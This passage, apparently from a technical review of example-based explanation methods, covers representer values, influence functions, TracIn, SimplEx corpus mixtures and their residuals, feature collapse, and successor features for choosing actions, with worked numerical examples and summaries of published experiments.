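Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, give a less favorable reason why the same images might keep appearing. They computed representer values for four test images that a CIFAR-10 network had put in the same class, and the same three training images ranked highest, in the same order, for all four.

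This happens because the coefficients vary much more than similarity in h does among images of one class. If a model gives one training example's label a probability of 0.99 and another's a probability of 0.1, the second example's coefficient is 90 times as large. Differences in similarity therefore rarely change the order, so the ranking describes the class and explains almost nothing about why this image got its score.

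Comparing two inputs can recover some of the missing detail. In the worked example, the input (2, 0) has an output of 0.8, with representer values of 1.2 and −0.4. The first training example dominates both this output and the one for (2, 1), but the 0.2 difference between the outputs comes entirely from the second. Subtracting the class's average representation from h compares one input with its class in the same way, and the difference still splits exactly over the training examples. This only partly solves the problem, because the large coefficients still multiply whatever difference remains.

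Sui and colleagues also found that the top examples for a single test image changed when they varied λ from 0.00001 to 0.1. This objection is harder to answer, because λ belongs to the refit rather than the original model, and the theorem gives an exact split at every λ. Anyone using the method should at least repeat it with several values of λ and distrust examples that appear at only one of them.

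#### Local Jacobian expansion

Their alternative avoids the refit. It starts from the trained weights w, where the gradient of the average loss should be close to zero, and takes one small step uphill to nearby weights w*. Let gᵢ be example i's gradient at w*, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how the gradient changes as the weights change. To first order, the gradient at w is

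0 ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ + H(w − w*)

Solving for w and multiplying by h gives

w·h ≈ Σᵢ [(w*·h)/n − (H⁻¹gᵢ)·h/n]

The sum has no λ and describes the original model. Multiplying by H⁻¹ also makes examples with large errors less dominant. On the same four test images, the method picked different top examples for each image, and these hardly changed with the size of the uphill step. When Sui and colleagues flipped 20–30% of the labels in several datasets, the method was slightly better than the original method at finding the wrong labels. The largest gain was about 3%, or some 60 more wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

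However, the method is better understood as a way of ranking examples by their estimated effect than as a way of dividing up the output. The first term, (w*·h)/n, is the same for every example, and because w* is close to w, its sum over the examples is nearly the whole output. If the output is 5 and there are 10,000 examples, each one starts with a share of about 0.0005. The second term determines the ranking, and Sui and colleagues point out that it is very similar to an influence function.

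### A share is not the effect of removal

The worked example shows that removing a training example can change the output by an amount different from its representer value, even when the encoder is fixed and the theorem holds exactly.

If we remove the first example and refit, keeping λ and the other example's weight in the loss the same, the output at (2, 1) falls from 0.6 to 0, because the remaining example has target 0, which w = (0, 0) fits perfectly. The first example's share was 1.2, twice the actual change. The second example's share also disappears, because that example lowered the weights only to offset the first example's effect. If we remove the second example instead, w becomes (0.5, 0) and the output rises to 1.

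| Example | Representer value | Change in output after removal | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.36 |
| Second | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.16 |

An example with a share of zero can even be responsible for the whole output. At h = (0, 1) the output is −0.2. The first example's share is 0, because h₁·h = 0, and the second example's share is −0.2. But without the first example, the weights and the output are both zero.

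Duplicates cause the opposite problem. Suppose ten identical examples each have a single feature equal to 1 and a target of 1, and 2λn is again 1. The weight is 10/11, about 0.91, and each copy contributes 0.091 to the output at h = 1. Removing one copy lowers the output by only 0.009, because refitting on the other nine gives nearly the same weight. Removing all ten lowers it by 0.91. Such group effects are common in real data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports that related examples usually have a much larger effect together than the sum of their individual effects.

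Representer values add up to the output and describe what the final weights consist of. The effect of removing an example is a different quantity, and it is the one needed to decide whether to delete the example or to claim that the model gave an answer because of it.

#### Influence functions

Measuring the effect of removal directly means retraining once for every example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate it without retraining, by calculating how the trained parameters would move if one example's loss were weighted very slightly more or less. If the loss is strictly convex and training has reached its minimum, changing the weight of example i's loss by a small ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹gᵢ, where H and gᵢ are evaluated at the trained parameters and H includes any penalty. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated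 change in a linear output is (H⁻¹gᵢ)·h/n.

In the table, the estimates have the right signs but are too small, which is expected because removing one of two examples isn't a small change. With thousands of examples and a convex loss, the approximation can be very accurate.

The influence-function estimate is less reliable for whole deep networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey gives several reasons: training has often not converged, H may not be invertible without an added constant that is hard to choose, and the formula resembles a small adjustment of the finished model more than retraining from scratch. The survey also reports an analysis by Bae and colleagues, who argue that influence functions accurately answer a different question, roughly what removing the example would do if the model's other predictions had to stay close to their current values. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics,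 but it doesn't help someone who needs to know the result of retraining.

### The encoder learned from the same examples

The calculations so far kept the encoder fixed. In practice the training examples usually shaped the encoder too, so removing one changes every representation, including h. No coefficient in the readout can account for this change. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite attacks that plant malicious training examples. Some of these attacks are clearly visible in the last layer, while others, on the same architecture and dataset, are visible only in the first.

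This objection doesn't apply when the encoder was trained on other data. If a hospital freezes a pretrained image encoder and fits only a readout to its own 2,000 scans, those scans have no effect on the encoder, so the representer values account for their full contribution. When the encoder and readout are trained together, the values still correctly describe the readout, but they don't explain how the encoder came to place two examples close together.

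### Retraining tests on text

In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) tested whether last-layer methods identify examples that matter in retraining. They fine-tuned BERT on 50,000 comments labelled as toxic or not. For each of 40 test comments, they removed the 10 to 100 training examples that a method ranked as most supportive and retrained the whole model, averaging over 10 runs for each number removed. If the ranking is right, the score for the correct class should fall. They also removed the most opposing examples, which should raise the score. They ran a similar test on news articles in four categories.

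TracIn, a competing method, multiplies the gradient of the loss on a training example by the gradient on the test example at several points during training. It can use the weights of any layer. The table gives the average change in the score.

| Ranking method | Toxicity: supporting removed | Toxicity: opposing removed | News: supporting removed | News: opposing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer values | −0.008 | +0.021 | −0.016 | +0.028 |
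| Influence functions, last layer | −0.008 | +0.014 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | +0.023 | −0.021 | +0.028 |
| Word overlap and loss gradients | −0.067 | +0.063 | −0.090 | +0.072 |
| TracIn, word embeddings | −0.100 | +0.149 | −0.166 | +0.130 |

All three last-layer methods did about equally badly, so the problem seems to lie in the last layer and not in the representer coefficients. Replacing similarity in h with a count of shared words, weighted by rarity, worked several times better. The best method used the gradients of the word embeddings, the first layer of the network. It scores only words that the two texts share, but its gradients pass through all the later layers and so depend on context. With RoBERTa, a related model, the gap was smaller but still clear.

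The paper attributes the failure to a "cancellation effect". By the last layer, examples share most of their features, so their gradients point in similar directions. In a small convolutional network, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Many examples then get large scores with opposite signs that mostly cancel, so a large score no longer means that an example made a difference. In that network, removing the examples that last-layer TracIn ranked as most opposing lowered the score it should have raised.

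This is strong evidence against using representer values to predict how removing training examples would affect a fully trained text classifier. It isn't evidence that the split of the readout is wrong, since the split isn't meant to predict the effect of retraining. The paper warns that the result may not hold when the model generates text or when only the last layer is fine-tuned, which is the case where the fixed-encoder assumption is true.

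### Generalized representers

The theorem's product of a coefficient and a similarity raises the question of what other products one could use. Tsai and colleagues answer it with axioms. Let φᵢ(x) be the score that training example i gets for input x. They propose six conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the model's output.
- **Self-explanation:** an example that scores zero for itself scores zero for every input.
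- **Symmetric zero:** if two examples have non-zero scores for themselves and the first scores zero for the second, the second scores zero for the first.
- **Symmetric cycle:** around any loop of training examples, the product of the scores is the same in both directions.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change in x changes the scores only slightly.
- **Irreducibility:** for any group of training examples, the matrix of their scores for one another has a determinant of at least zero.

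They prove that the last five conditions hold exactly when φᵢ(x) = αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K is a continuous positive-definite kernel, a measure of similarity that behaves like a dot product. The original method uses K = hᵢ·h. Other kernels compare gradients across the whole network or insert H⁻¹ between the two examples, as influence functions do.

As written, the irreducibility condition is too strong. For a single example, it requires the example's score for itself to be at least zero. In the worked example, the second training example scores −0.2 × 2 = −0.4 for itself, so the condition rules out the inhibitory examples that Yeh and colleagues wanted to find. Applying the condition to the kernel alone would avoid this problem.

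The axioms also don't settle the choice between shares and removal effects. For a readout fitted with squared error on a fixed encoder, the exact effect of removing an example is also a coefficient times a kernel, hᵢᵀH⁻¹h. Efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the output, separates the two, so requiring it already assumes that shares are wanted. In the table for the worked example, the outputs lost by removing each example are 0.6 and −0.4, which add up to 0.2, while the output is 0.6.

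Even efficiency can't always hold exactly, because for a given kernel the model's output may not be a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Tsai and colleagues then fit the closest such sum, which brings back the gap between the original model and its refitted stand-in. A variant that needs less computation takes the coefficients from the original model's loss derivatives, but its scores may not add up to the output.

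### Language models

A language model's readout fits the theorem's assumptions poorly. Every predicted token counts as a training example, so a training set can contain trillions of them. The last layer is also unlikely to be at a stationary point. Some recent work still uses representer values as a baseline, for example *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025). But most methods for language models either compare gradients or compare representations without the coefficients αᵢ.

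The compute required is a large part of the reason. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), influence functions in their original form are intractable at this scale, although methods that compress each example's gradient have been scaled to models with 70 billion parameters. Comparing representations takes even less compute. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) tries to keep this advantage by optimising the representations for attribution.

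In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods and found that those needing little compute do not identify the same examples as those needing a lot. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks and scored 1,000 documents for each combination. One method was the dot product of the final-layer states at the last token, which is hᵢ·h without the coefficient. Others used gradients, separate text-embedding models or shared words.

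The study then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used word overlap and the other used text embeddings. So hᵢ·h is a poor substitute for gradients if the aim is to find the same documents. The study deliberately doesn't test which method is right, and any of them, or none, could be accurate despite the low agreement.

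Final-layer similarity, and some gradient and embedding methods, sometimes placed documents about refusing unsafe requests next to documents about the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the two have no topic in common. The model may treat them alike because both call for a standard reply. That similarity could be real, but it can mislead a reader looking for the source of a particular statement.

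The proper check would again be to retrain without the highest-ranked documents. According to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), repeated retraining takes too much compute for large language models, so researchers also judge methods by how well they select training data or trace facts to their sources. A method can do well on these tasks without correctly estimating the effect of removing a document. For example, tracing a fact may only require finding a document that states it, even if the model would have known the fact without that document.

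## Splitting an output over chosen reference examples

Training examples are often awkward to use in explanations. A hospital that buys a risk model may not have access to the records it was trained on, and its doctors may learn more from a comparison with patients they have treated. SimplEx, which Crabbé and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets the user choose the reference examples, called the corpus. It rebuilds the new input's representation as a mixture of the corpus representations. Because the readout is linear, the output for the rebuilt representation is the same mixture of the corpus outputs.

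The representer theorem explains the readout weights, whereas SimplEx takes them as given and describes where h lies among examples the user knows. The corpus can therefore include examples from outside the model's training data.

### From a corpus to an output

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a corpus of C examples. Their labels aren't needed.
2. Run the model on each of them and record its representation hᵢ and output yᵢ.
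3. Encode the new input as h. Find the corpus weights λ₁ to λ_C, none negative and all adding up to one, that bring the mixture ĥ = Σ λᵢhᵢ as close to h as possible.
4. Measure the corpus residual, r = ‖h − ĥ‖.
5. Apply the same weights to the corpus outputs to get ŷ = Σ λᵢyᵢ.

Such mixtures form the convex hull of the corpus, so step 3 is a search for the point in the hull nearest to h. Crabbé and colleagues do this by gradient descent on unrestricted numbers, which a softmax turns into valid weights. To get an explanation with only K examples, they add a penalty that pushes the other C − K weights towards zero.

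The weights have to add up to one because of the constant c. Mixing the outputs gives

Σ λᵢ(Whᵢ + c) = Wĥ + c Σ λᵢ

and the last term equals c only if Σ λᵢ = 1. If the weights added up to 0.9 and c were 50, the mixture would be 5 too low. Because the weights are also non-negative, ŷ always lies between the lowest and highest corpus outputs. A patient whose score is higher than everyone's in the corpus can't be matched exactly.

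The yᵢ are the model's outputs for the corpus patients, not their actual outcomes. If the model gave a low risk to a corpus patient who then died, the mixture uses the low risk. The true outcome is still useful, because it shows that the model was wrong about a case it treats as similar to the one being explained.

Subtracting the mixture's output from the model's gives y − ŷ = W(h − ĥ), since the constants cancel. Therefore

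‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · r

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. For a single output, this is the length of w. Anyone with the model can compute y − ŷ directly, so the bound isn't needed to find the error. It shows that a small residual guarantees a close match in every output at once (unless ‖W‖ is large).

### A worked mixture

Suppose the output is y = 2h₁ + h₂ and the corpus has three examples. A new input with h = (1, 2) has an output of 4.

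| Corpus example | Its output | Corpus weight | Share of the new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |

The weights rebuild (1, 2) exactly, so the residual is zero and the shares add up to 4.

The point (5, 0) lies outside the hull. Its nearest point in the hull is (4, 0), which gets all the weight, and the residual is 1. The true output is 10 and the mixture gives 8. The error of 2 is within the bound of √5 × 1 ≈ 2.24. A complete explanation would list the missing 2 as a separate term, since y = Σ λᵢyᵢ + w·(h − ĥ) holds exactly for any point.

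A close match in the output doesn't imply a close match in the representation. The nearest hull point to (5, −2) is also (4, 0), and both have an output of 8. The residual has length 2.24 but lies entirely in the readout's null space. A user who checked only the outputs would conclude that this input is just like the example at (4, 0).

### Several explanations can fit

Suppose we add a fourth example, (2, 2), with an output of 6. The point (1, 2) now has a second exact explanation, with weights of 1/2 on (2, 2), 1/4 on (0, 4) and 1/4 on (0, 0). The shares are 3, 1 and 0, which again add up to 4. The example with the highest output had a weight of 1/4 in the first explanation but is absent from the second. Both explanations use three examples, so we can't choose between them by preferring the shorter one, and any weighted average of the two is also exact.

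Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if the corpus is affinely independent, meaning no example's representation is a combination of the others' with coefficients that sum to one. With d features, at most d + 1 examples can satisfy this. Their networks have 50 features in the last hidden layer, so the limit is 51 examples, but their corpora have 100 or more. A user could add only examples that keep the corpus affinely independent, but a smaller corpus has a smaller hull and leaves larger residuals.

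A more practical check is to compute the range of weights each example can have across all exact explanations. In the four-example corpus, (2, 2) can have any weight from 0 to 1/2 and (4, 0) any weight from 0 to 1/4. Only the weight of (0, 0) is fixed, at 1/4, so it is the only one that doesn't depend on which explanation the optimiser returns.

In *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*, Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026) replace the chosen corpus with a set of extreme points found from the representations themselves, and describe each decision as a mixture of these points. Using fewer points leaves less room for competing explanations, but an extreme point may not match any case the user knows.

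#### Changes of coordinates

Exact weights don't depend on the coordinates of h. If h = Σ λᵢhᵢ, then Ah = Σ λᵢAhᵢ for any matrix A, so an invertible change of coordinates leaves the set of exact explanations unchanged. This is an advantage over splitting an output by hidden features, where such a change can alter every feature's share.

Outside the hull, the weights depend on which point in the hull is nearest, and an invertible change to the features can alter that. For example, the point (3, 3) has an output of 9 and lies outside the hull of the original three examples. The nearest point in the hull is (2, 2), halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4), so each of those examples gets a weight of 1/2 and the mixture's output is 6. Rescaling a ReLU unit so that the first feature doubles and its readout weight halves changes neither the model's outputs nor the feature contributions. But it changes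 this explanation, because the point moves to (6, 3) and the nearest mixture then has weights of 0.65 and 0.35 and an output of 6.6.

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022), from the same research group as SimplEx, proves that the weights stay the same under orthogonal changes of coordinates, such as rotations and reflections. These changes preserve all distances, so the nearest point stays the nearest. For other changes, the user has to decide how to measure distance, for example by first scaling every feature to the same variance.

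The exact explanations of a point well inside the hull of a large corpus don't depend on the coordinates, but there are many of them. A point outside the hull usually has only one best explanation, which does depend on the coordinates.

#### Changes of input that leave the output alone

Some models are built so that certain changes to the input, such as shifting a heart recording in time, don't affect the output. Ideally, these changes shouldn't affect the explanation either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) tested this on time series, graphs, text and images. Explanations based on comparing representations, including SimplEx's, were reliably unaffected only when the layer they used was also unaffected, since h can change even when the output doesn't.

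The paper's remedy is to compute the explanation for every shifted version of the input and average the results. This suits SimplEx well because averages of valid corpus weights are still non-negative and add up to one. If the weights are exact for each version, their average also reproduces the output, since all the versions have the same output and the readout is linear.

### Tracing the mixture back to the input

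The corpus weights tell a doctor which patients the model treats as similar, but not whether the similarity comes from age, tumour stage or something else. SimplEx addresses this with integrated Jacobians. It takes a baseline input x⁰, moves in a straight line from there to a corpus example xᶜ, and adds up how much each input feature moves the representation along the way:

jᵢ = (xᵢᶜ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt

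Each jᵢ is a vector with as many entries as h. The vectors for one corpus example add up to hᶜ − h⁰, the difference between its representation and the baseline's.

The XOR network from the start of this report is an example, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the corpus example. Along the line between them, both inputs grow at the same rate, and the second hidden unit switches on halfway. Each input gets the vector (1, 0.5), and the two add up to (2, 1), the representation of (1, 1). Applying the readout to these vectors gives the integrated gradients of the output, which are 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 for each input. The output is 0 at both ends of the line, so splitting it gives neither input any credit, although both changed the representation.

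To turn each vector into a single number, SimplEx measures how far it points from the baseline towards the new input:

pᵢ = (h − h⁰)·jᵢ / ‖h − h⁰‖²

A positive value means that the feature moves its corpus example in the same direction as the new input. When each value is multiplied by its example's corpus weight, the results add up to one if the mixture is exact, but generally not otherwise. For the point (5, 0) above, with a baseline representation of (0, 0), the weighted values add up to 0.8.

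The values depend on the baseline. Crabbé and colleagues use a black image for handwritten digits and a patient with average features for the medical data. The straight line can pass through inputs that no real patient would have.

The method was tested on a corpus of 500 images of digits by blacking out the most important pixels of each image and measuring how much the residual grew. When only a few pixels were changed, the residual grew more if projected Jacobians had chosen them than if integrated gradients had. With many pixels, the two did equally well. The comparison is biased towards the new method, because the residual measures changes in the representation, whereas integrated gradients rank pixels by their effect on the output.

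### How well a few examples fit

Crabbé and colleagues used R² to measure the quality of the mixtures on two networks, and repeated everything 10 times. One network uses records from the American SEER programme to predict whether a patient will die of prostate cancer, and its corpus had 100 patients. The other recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and its corpus had 1,000 images.

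With about five corpus examples, R² was close to 1 in both the representation and the output of both networks. The fit was usually better in the output, which makes sense because most directions in the representation (at least 48 of 50 in the prostate network) don't affect the output.

SimplEx fitted better than averages of the nearest corpus examples. Part of this advantage is guaranteed, because such an average is itself a point in the hull and SimplEx searches for the best point there. The more informative finding is that the averages got worse beyond a small number of neighbours because they had to include irrelevant examples, which SimplEx could give a weight near zero. SimplEx also fitted well on simulated time series.

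Good fits are weaker evidence when the encoder packs each class tightly. According to *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one property of neural collapse is that a classifier maps inputs of the same class to similar or even identical features. If that happened fully for digits, ten examples, one per digit, would be enough to rebuild nearly all the features, and the explanation for a 3 would just be another 3. The published R² values don't measure how much within-class detail the mixtures captured.

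#### The poor representer reconstructions

In the same experiments, representer values reconstructed the outputs much worse than always predicting the average would have, with an R² of about −66 million for prostate cancer and −7.2 for digits. The supplement offers two explanations: the experiment summed over only the corpus instead of the whole training set, and the networks had probably not reached the stationary point that the theorem requires.

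Both explanations are convincing, and the formula suggests why the prostate result was so much worse. The coefficients are inversely proportional to the strength of the L2 penalty, which was 0.00001 for the prostate network and 0.1 for the digit network, so the same mismatch would be 10,000 times larger in the prostate network and its square 100 million times larger. The experiment also took the coefficients straight from the trained networks, without the refit that Yeh and colleagues prescribe. It shows that representer values can't be used with an arbitrary corpus, but it isn't a fair test of the method as they designed it.

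The strong penalty also affected the SimplEx results, because it lowered the digit network's accuracy from over 99% to 94–96%. The fits therefore describe a less accurate network than people would normally use.

#### A later comparison

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* compared SimplEx with nearest neighbours, influence functions and TracIn on encoders trained without labels. Each method ranked 1,000 training examples by their importance to each of 1,000 test inputs. For every method, the top examples shared the input's label much more often than the bottom ones. SimplEx and nearest neighbours usually did better by this measure than the two gradient-based methods.

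This is more a sanity check than a test of explanations, because a method can find examples with the right label without identifying what the model relied on. The paper's comparison of four encoders, trained on digits for different tasks, is more useful for interpreting a mixture. When the encoders ranked the same examples by closeness, the correlations between their scores were only 0.06 to 0.12. The examples in an explanation therefore depend on the features the encoder learned to represent, and a different encoder may match the same patient with quite different people.

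### The study with ten clinicians

Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians one explanation. The model had predicted that a patient, "Joe", would die of prostate cancer, and the explanation described him as a mixture of 66% "Bill", who had died of it, and 34% "Max", who had survived. The clinicians also saw which features made Bill and Max similar to Joe, and then rated five statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
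|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Making the weights equal loses valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make patients similar or different | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| It is important that clinicians can choose the corpus | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had survived, this would cast doubt on Joe's prediction | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The clearest result is that clinicians wanted to see input features, which the weights alone don't provide. They were split on choosing the corpus, one of the method's main selling points, although the option does no harm to those who don't want it. The study collected clinicians' opinions of one example and didn't test whether the explanations helped them notice wrong predictions.

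Two further cases suggest that they might. Both concern British patients whom a model trained on American records had misclassified. Each prediction was explained with 1,000 American patients and then with 1,000 British ones. For the first patient, both mixtures consisted mostly of people the model had also misclassified, which is a good reason to doubt the prediction. For the second, the American mixture contained similar patients the model had classified correctly, while the most important patient in the British mixture was one it had misclassified, so a doctor would see a warning only with the British corpus. Both cases are hand-picked errors, however, and finding out how often the warning is right would require a count over many correct and incorrect predictions.

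### Most new points lie outside the hull

An exact mixture exists only if h lies in the hull, which is rare when there are many features. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of N others if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly inside if N is above it. For d = 50, this threshold is about 670,000, far more than the 100 or 1,000 examples in the SimplEx experiments. The threshold is only a rough guide for real representations, which aren't spread evenly.

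They also checked the features of ResNet-18, an image classifier, using a million ImageNet training images and keeping only a random selection of its 512 features. With 10 features, 90% of test images lay inside the training images' hull. This fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that representations have far fewer degrees of freedom than features. He used a nonlinear network to compress the last hidden layer of several classifiers from 128 features to as few as 4 or 8 numbers, and the classifiers remained about as accurate. In the compressed space, most test points did lie inside the hull.

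This is a good point about what networks learn, but an exact mixture of the compressed numbers still needn't give the same mixture of outputs, because the output isn't linear in those numbers. For example, if each day on the weekday circle is compressed to its angle, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is an exact half-and-half mixture. But its logit for Monday is 0.90, while the average of the two days' logits for Monday is 0.81. In the original two coordinates, the point lies outside the hull with a residual of 0.10, which correctly indicates that the output may not match.

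As the same example shows, R² can be close to 1 when hardly any points lie inside the hull, because a point can be outside the hull and still very near it. The residual will rarely be zero, so users should compare it with the residuals of held-out cases that they know to be ordinary.

### The residual as a warning

Crabbé and colleagues suggest that doctors be more sceptical of predictions with a large residual. To test whether the residual detects unfamiliar patients, they mixed 100 British patients with 100 American ones and sorted them by residual from an American corpus. The British patients were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. Sorting by the SimplEx residual found them faster than sorting by the distance to an average of nearest neighbours, although no method separated the groups perfectly. In a similar test with handwritten letters mixed with digits, SimplEx and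 the nearest-neighbour methods did about equally well.

These tests show that the residual can detect a different population, but not that predictions with large residuals are wrong more often, which a doctor would want to know.

A small residual can also be misleading, because the hull includes the gaps between examples. If the corpus is (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1.5, 1.5) has a residual of zero but is more than 2 units from every example. The point (4.5, 0) has a larger residual, 0.5, but is only 0.5 units from the nearest example. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training points was a better guide to accuracy than being inside their hull, so it makes sense to report the distance to the nearest examples as well. Sun and colleagues' method for choosing actions, covered later, searches for the smallest enclosing hull.

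#### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar representations

A distance computed from h cannot detect a difference that the encoder has removed. Suppose the XOR network receives the input (5, −4), which is far from the four inputs it was designed for. Its entries sum to 1, so its representation is (1, 0), the same as for (0, 1). With those four inputs as the corpus, the residual is zero, and the method explains (5, −4) as if it were (0, 1).

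This problem is known as feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how an encoder trained without constraints can map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place, so a distance-based method gives confident results for both. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) traces it to classifiers discarding input information that doesn't help with the training data. The British patients differed in age and stage, which the risk model takes as inputs and probably relies on, but a group that differed only in something the encoder ignores would not have stood out.

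One remedy is to train the encoder so that distances in h are neither much smaller nor much larger than distances between the inputs (a bi-Lipschitz constraint). *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that this reduced collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Adding the task of reconstructing the input during training did not prevent collapse, and some features still vanished completely. A constraint like this has to be applied during training, so it can't help a model that is already in use.

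For a finished model, one can run known unfamiliar inputs through the encoder and compare their residuals with those of ordinary inputs. If the two groups' values don't overlap, the encoder hasn't collapsed one onto the other. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) applies the same reasoning to distances from the centre of each class. This test only covers the kinds of unfamiliar input that someone thought to try. Comparing the raw inputs can catch others. For example, the input (5, −4) is more than 5 units from all four normal XOR inputs, but this can't be seen from its encoding.

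## Choosing actions with a value that is linear in learned features

When a network's outputs are action values, an agent takes the action with the highest value. The same sums that explain an output then also determine which action the agent takes, which makes errors more serious. The agent is also most likely to act on errors that overestimate an action's value.

### Two ways to compute action values

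As mentioned at the start, a network can encode the situation s alone and give each action its own weights, or encode s together with each action a and share one weight vector. Writing Q for the action value, the two layouts are

Q(s, a) = wₐ·h(s) + cₐ  and  Q(s, a) = w·h(s, a) + c

The preference for action a over action b is the difference between their values:

(wₐ − w_b)·h(s) + cₐ − c_b  or  w·[h(s, a) − h(s, b)]

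The value is a sum over features whether each action has its own weights or all actions share one weight vector, but the two forms explain a preference differently. Suppose h(s) = (2, 1) measures how severe a patient's infection and kidney disease are. If drug a has weights (3, −2), drug b has weights (1, 0) and the constants are equal, the infection favours drug a by 4 and the kidney disease counts against it by 2. Facts about the patient therefore explain the preference. With a shared weight vector, the explanation is instead whatever differs between h(s, a) and h(s, b), such as the predicted speed of recovery and the side effects. Both explanations need features that stand for something nameable, which training doesn't guarantee.

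With separate weights, a record of drug a affects only the weights of drug a, so a rarely used drug has poorly determined weights. With shared weights, every record helps to determine w, but the encoder has to run once per candidate action. The layout with separate weights gets all the values from one run.

#### Continuous actions

Using a separate weight vector for each action requires a finite list of actions. A shared weight vector can also value a continuous action, such as a dose, but finding the best dose still takes a search because the value is linear in h, not in the dose. If it were linear in the dose, the best choice would always be the smallest or largest dose allowed. For example, if h(s, a) = (a, a²) and w = (4, −1), the value is 4a − a², which peaks at a dose of 2.

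Here the peak is easy to calculate, but a deep encoder can produce many peaks. An agent can score a sample of doses, follow the gradient uphill from several starting points, or train a second network to propose doses. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best dose. Because the value is linear in the features, its gradient with respect to the dose is a weighted sum of the features' gradients, which shows how each feature affects the search. At a dose of 1, the first feature contributes 4 to the gradient and the second contributes −2, so the value is still rising.

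### Successor features

An ordinary action-value network is trained for one goal and usually has to be retrained for a new one. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by separating what will happen from how much it is worth. They assume that the reward at each step is w·φ, where φ is a vector of features of that step and w is a vector of weights. For a delivery robot, φ could count deliveries and collisions.

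A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight in the action value. Since w is the same at every step, it can be taken out of the sum:

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w

The vector ψ^π(s, a) contains the successor features. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature after taking action a and then following policy π. A network can learn ψ in the same way as an action value, with φ in place of the reward:

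ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

where s′ is the next situation. So ψ is a representation of the situation and action, and w is its linear readout. If the entries of φ have clear meanings, so do those of ψ, and a preference can be explained as "two more deliveries and one more collision".

Barreto and colleagues point out that the assumption that reward is linear in the features φ isn't restrictive, because the reward itself can be one of the features. But then φ may be useless for any other goal, like the degenerate representation that contains only the answer. The method is useful when a small set of features covers many goals that people might have.

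#### Generalized policy improvement

New weights give the value of the old behaviour under the new goal, but not the best behaviour, because ψ^π assumes the robot will keep following π. Generalized policy improvement partly solves this by using several old policies. It scores each action by its highest value under any of them, then chooses the action with the highest score.

Suppose the robot has learned two policies and now chooses between actions a and b:

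| Action now, policy afterwards | ψ (deliveries, collisions) | Value with w = (1, −0.5) | Value with w = (1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then policy 1 | (3, 1) | 2.5 | −1 |
| b, then policy 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| a, then policy 2 | (4, 1) | 3.5 | 0 |
| b, then policy 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Without retraining, the robot chooses a when the penalty for a collision equals the value of half a delivery, and b when it equals the value of four deliveries. In both cases the best option with a is (4, 1), meaning four deliveries and one collision, and the best with b is (2, 0). Since a gives two more deliveries but also one more collision, the robot chooses b once the penalty exceeds the value of two deliveries.

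Barreto and colleagues prove that if every estimated value is within ε of the truth, the new policy π satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

for every situation and action. If the estimates are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every old one everywhere. The reason is that switching to the best old policy for one step can't hurt, and neither can doing so again at the next step. The policy can also beat all the old ones, because it can follow different ones in different situations.

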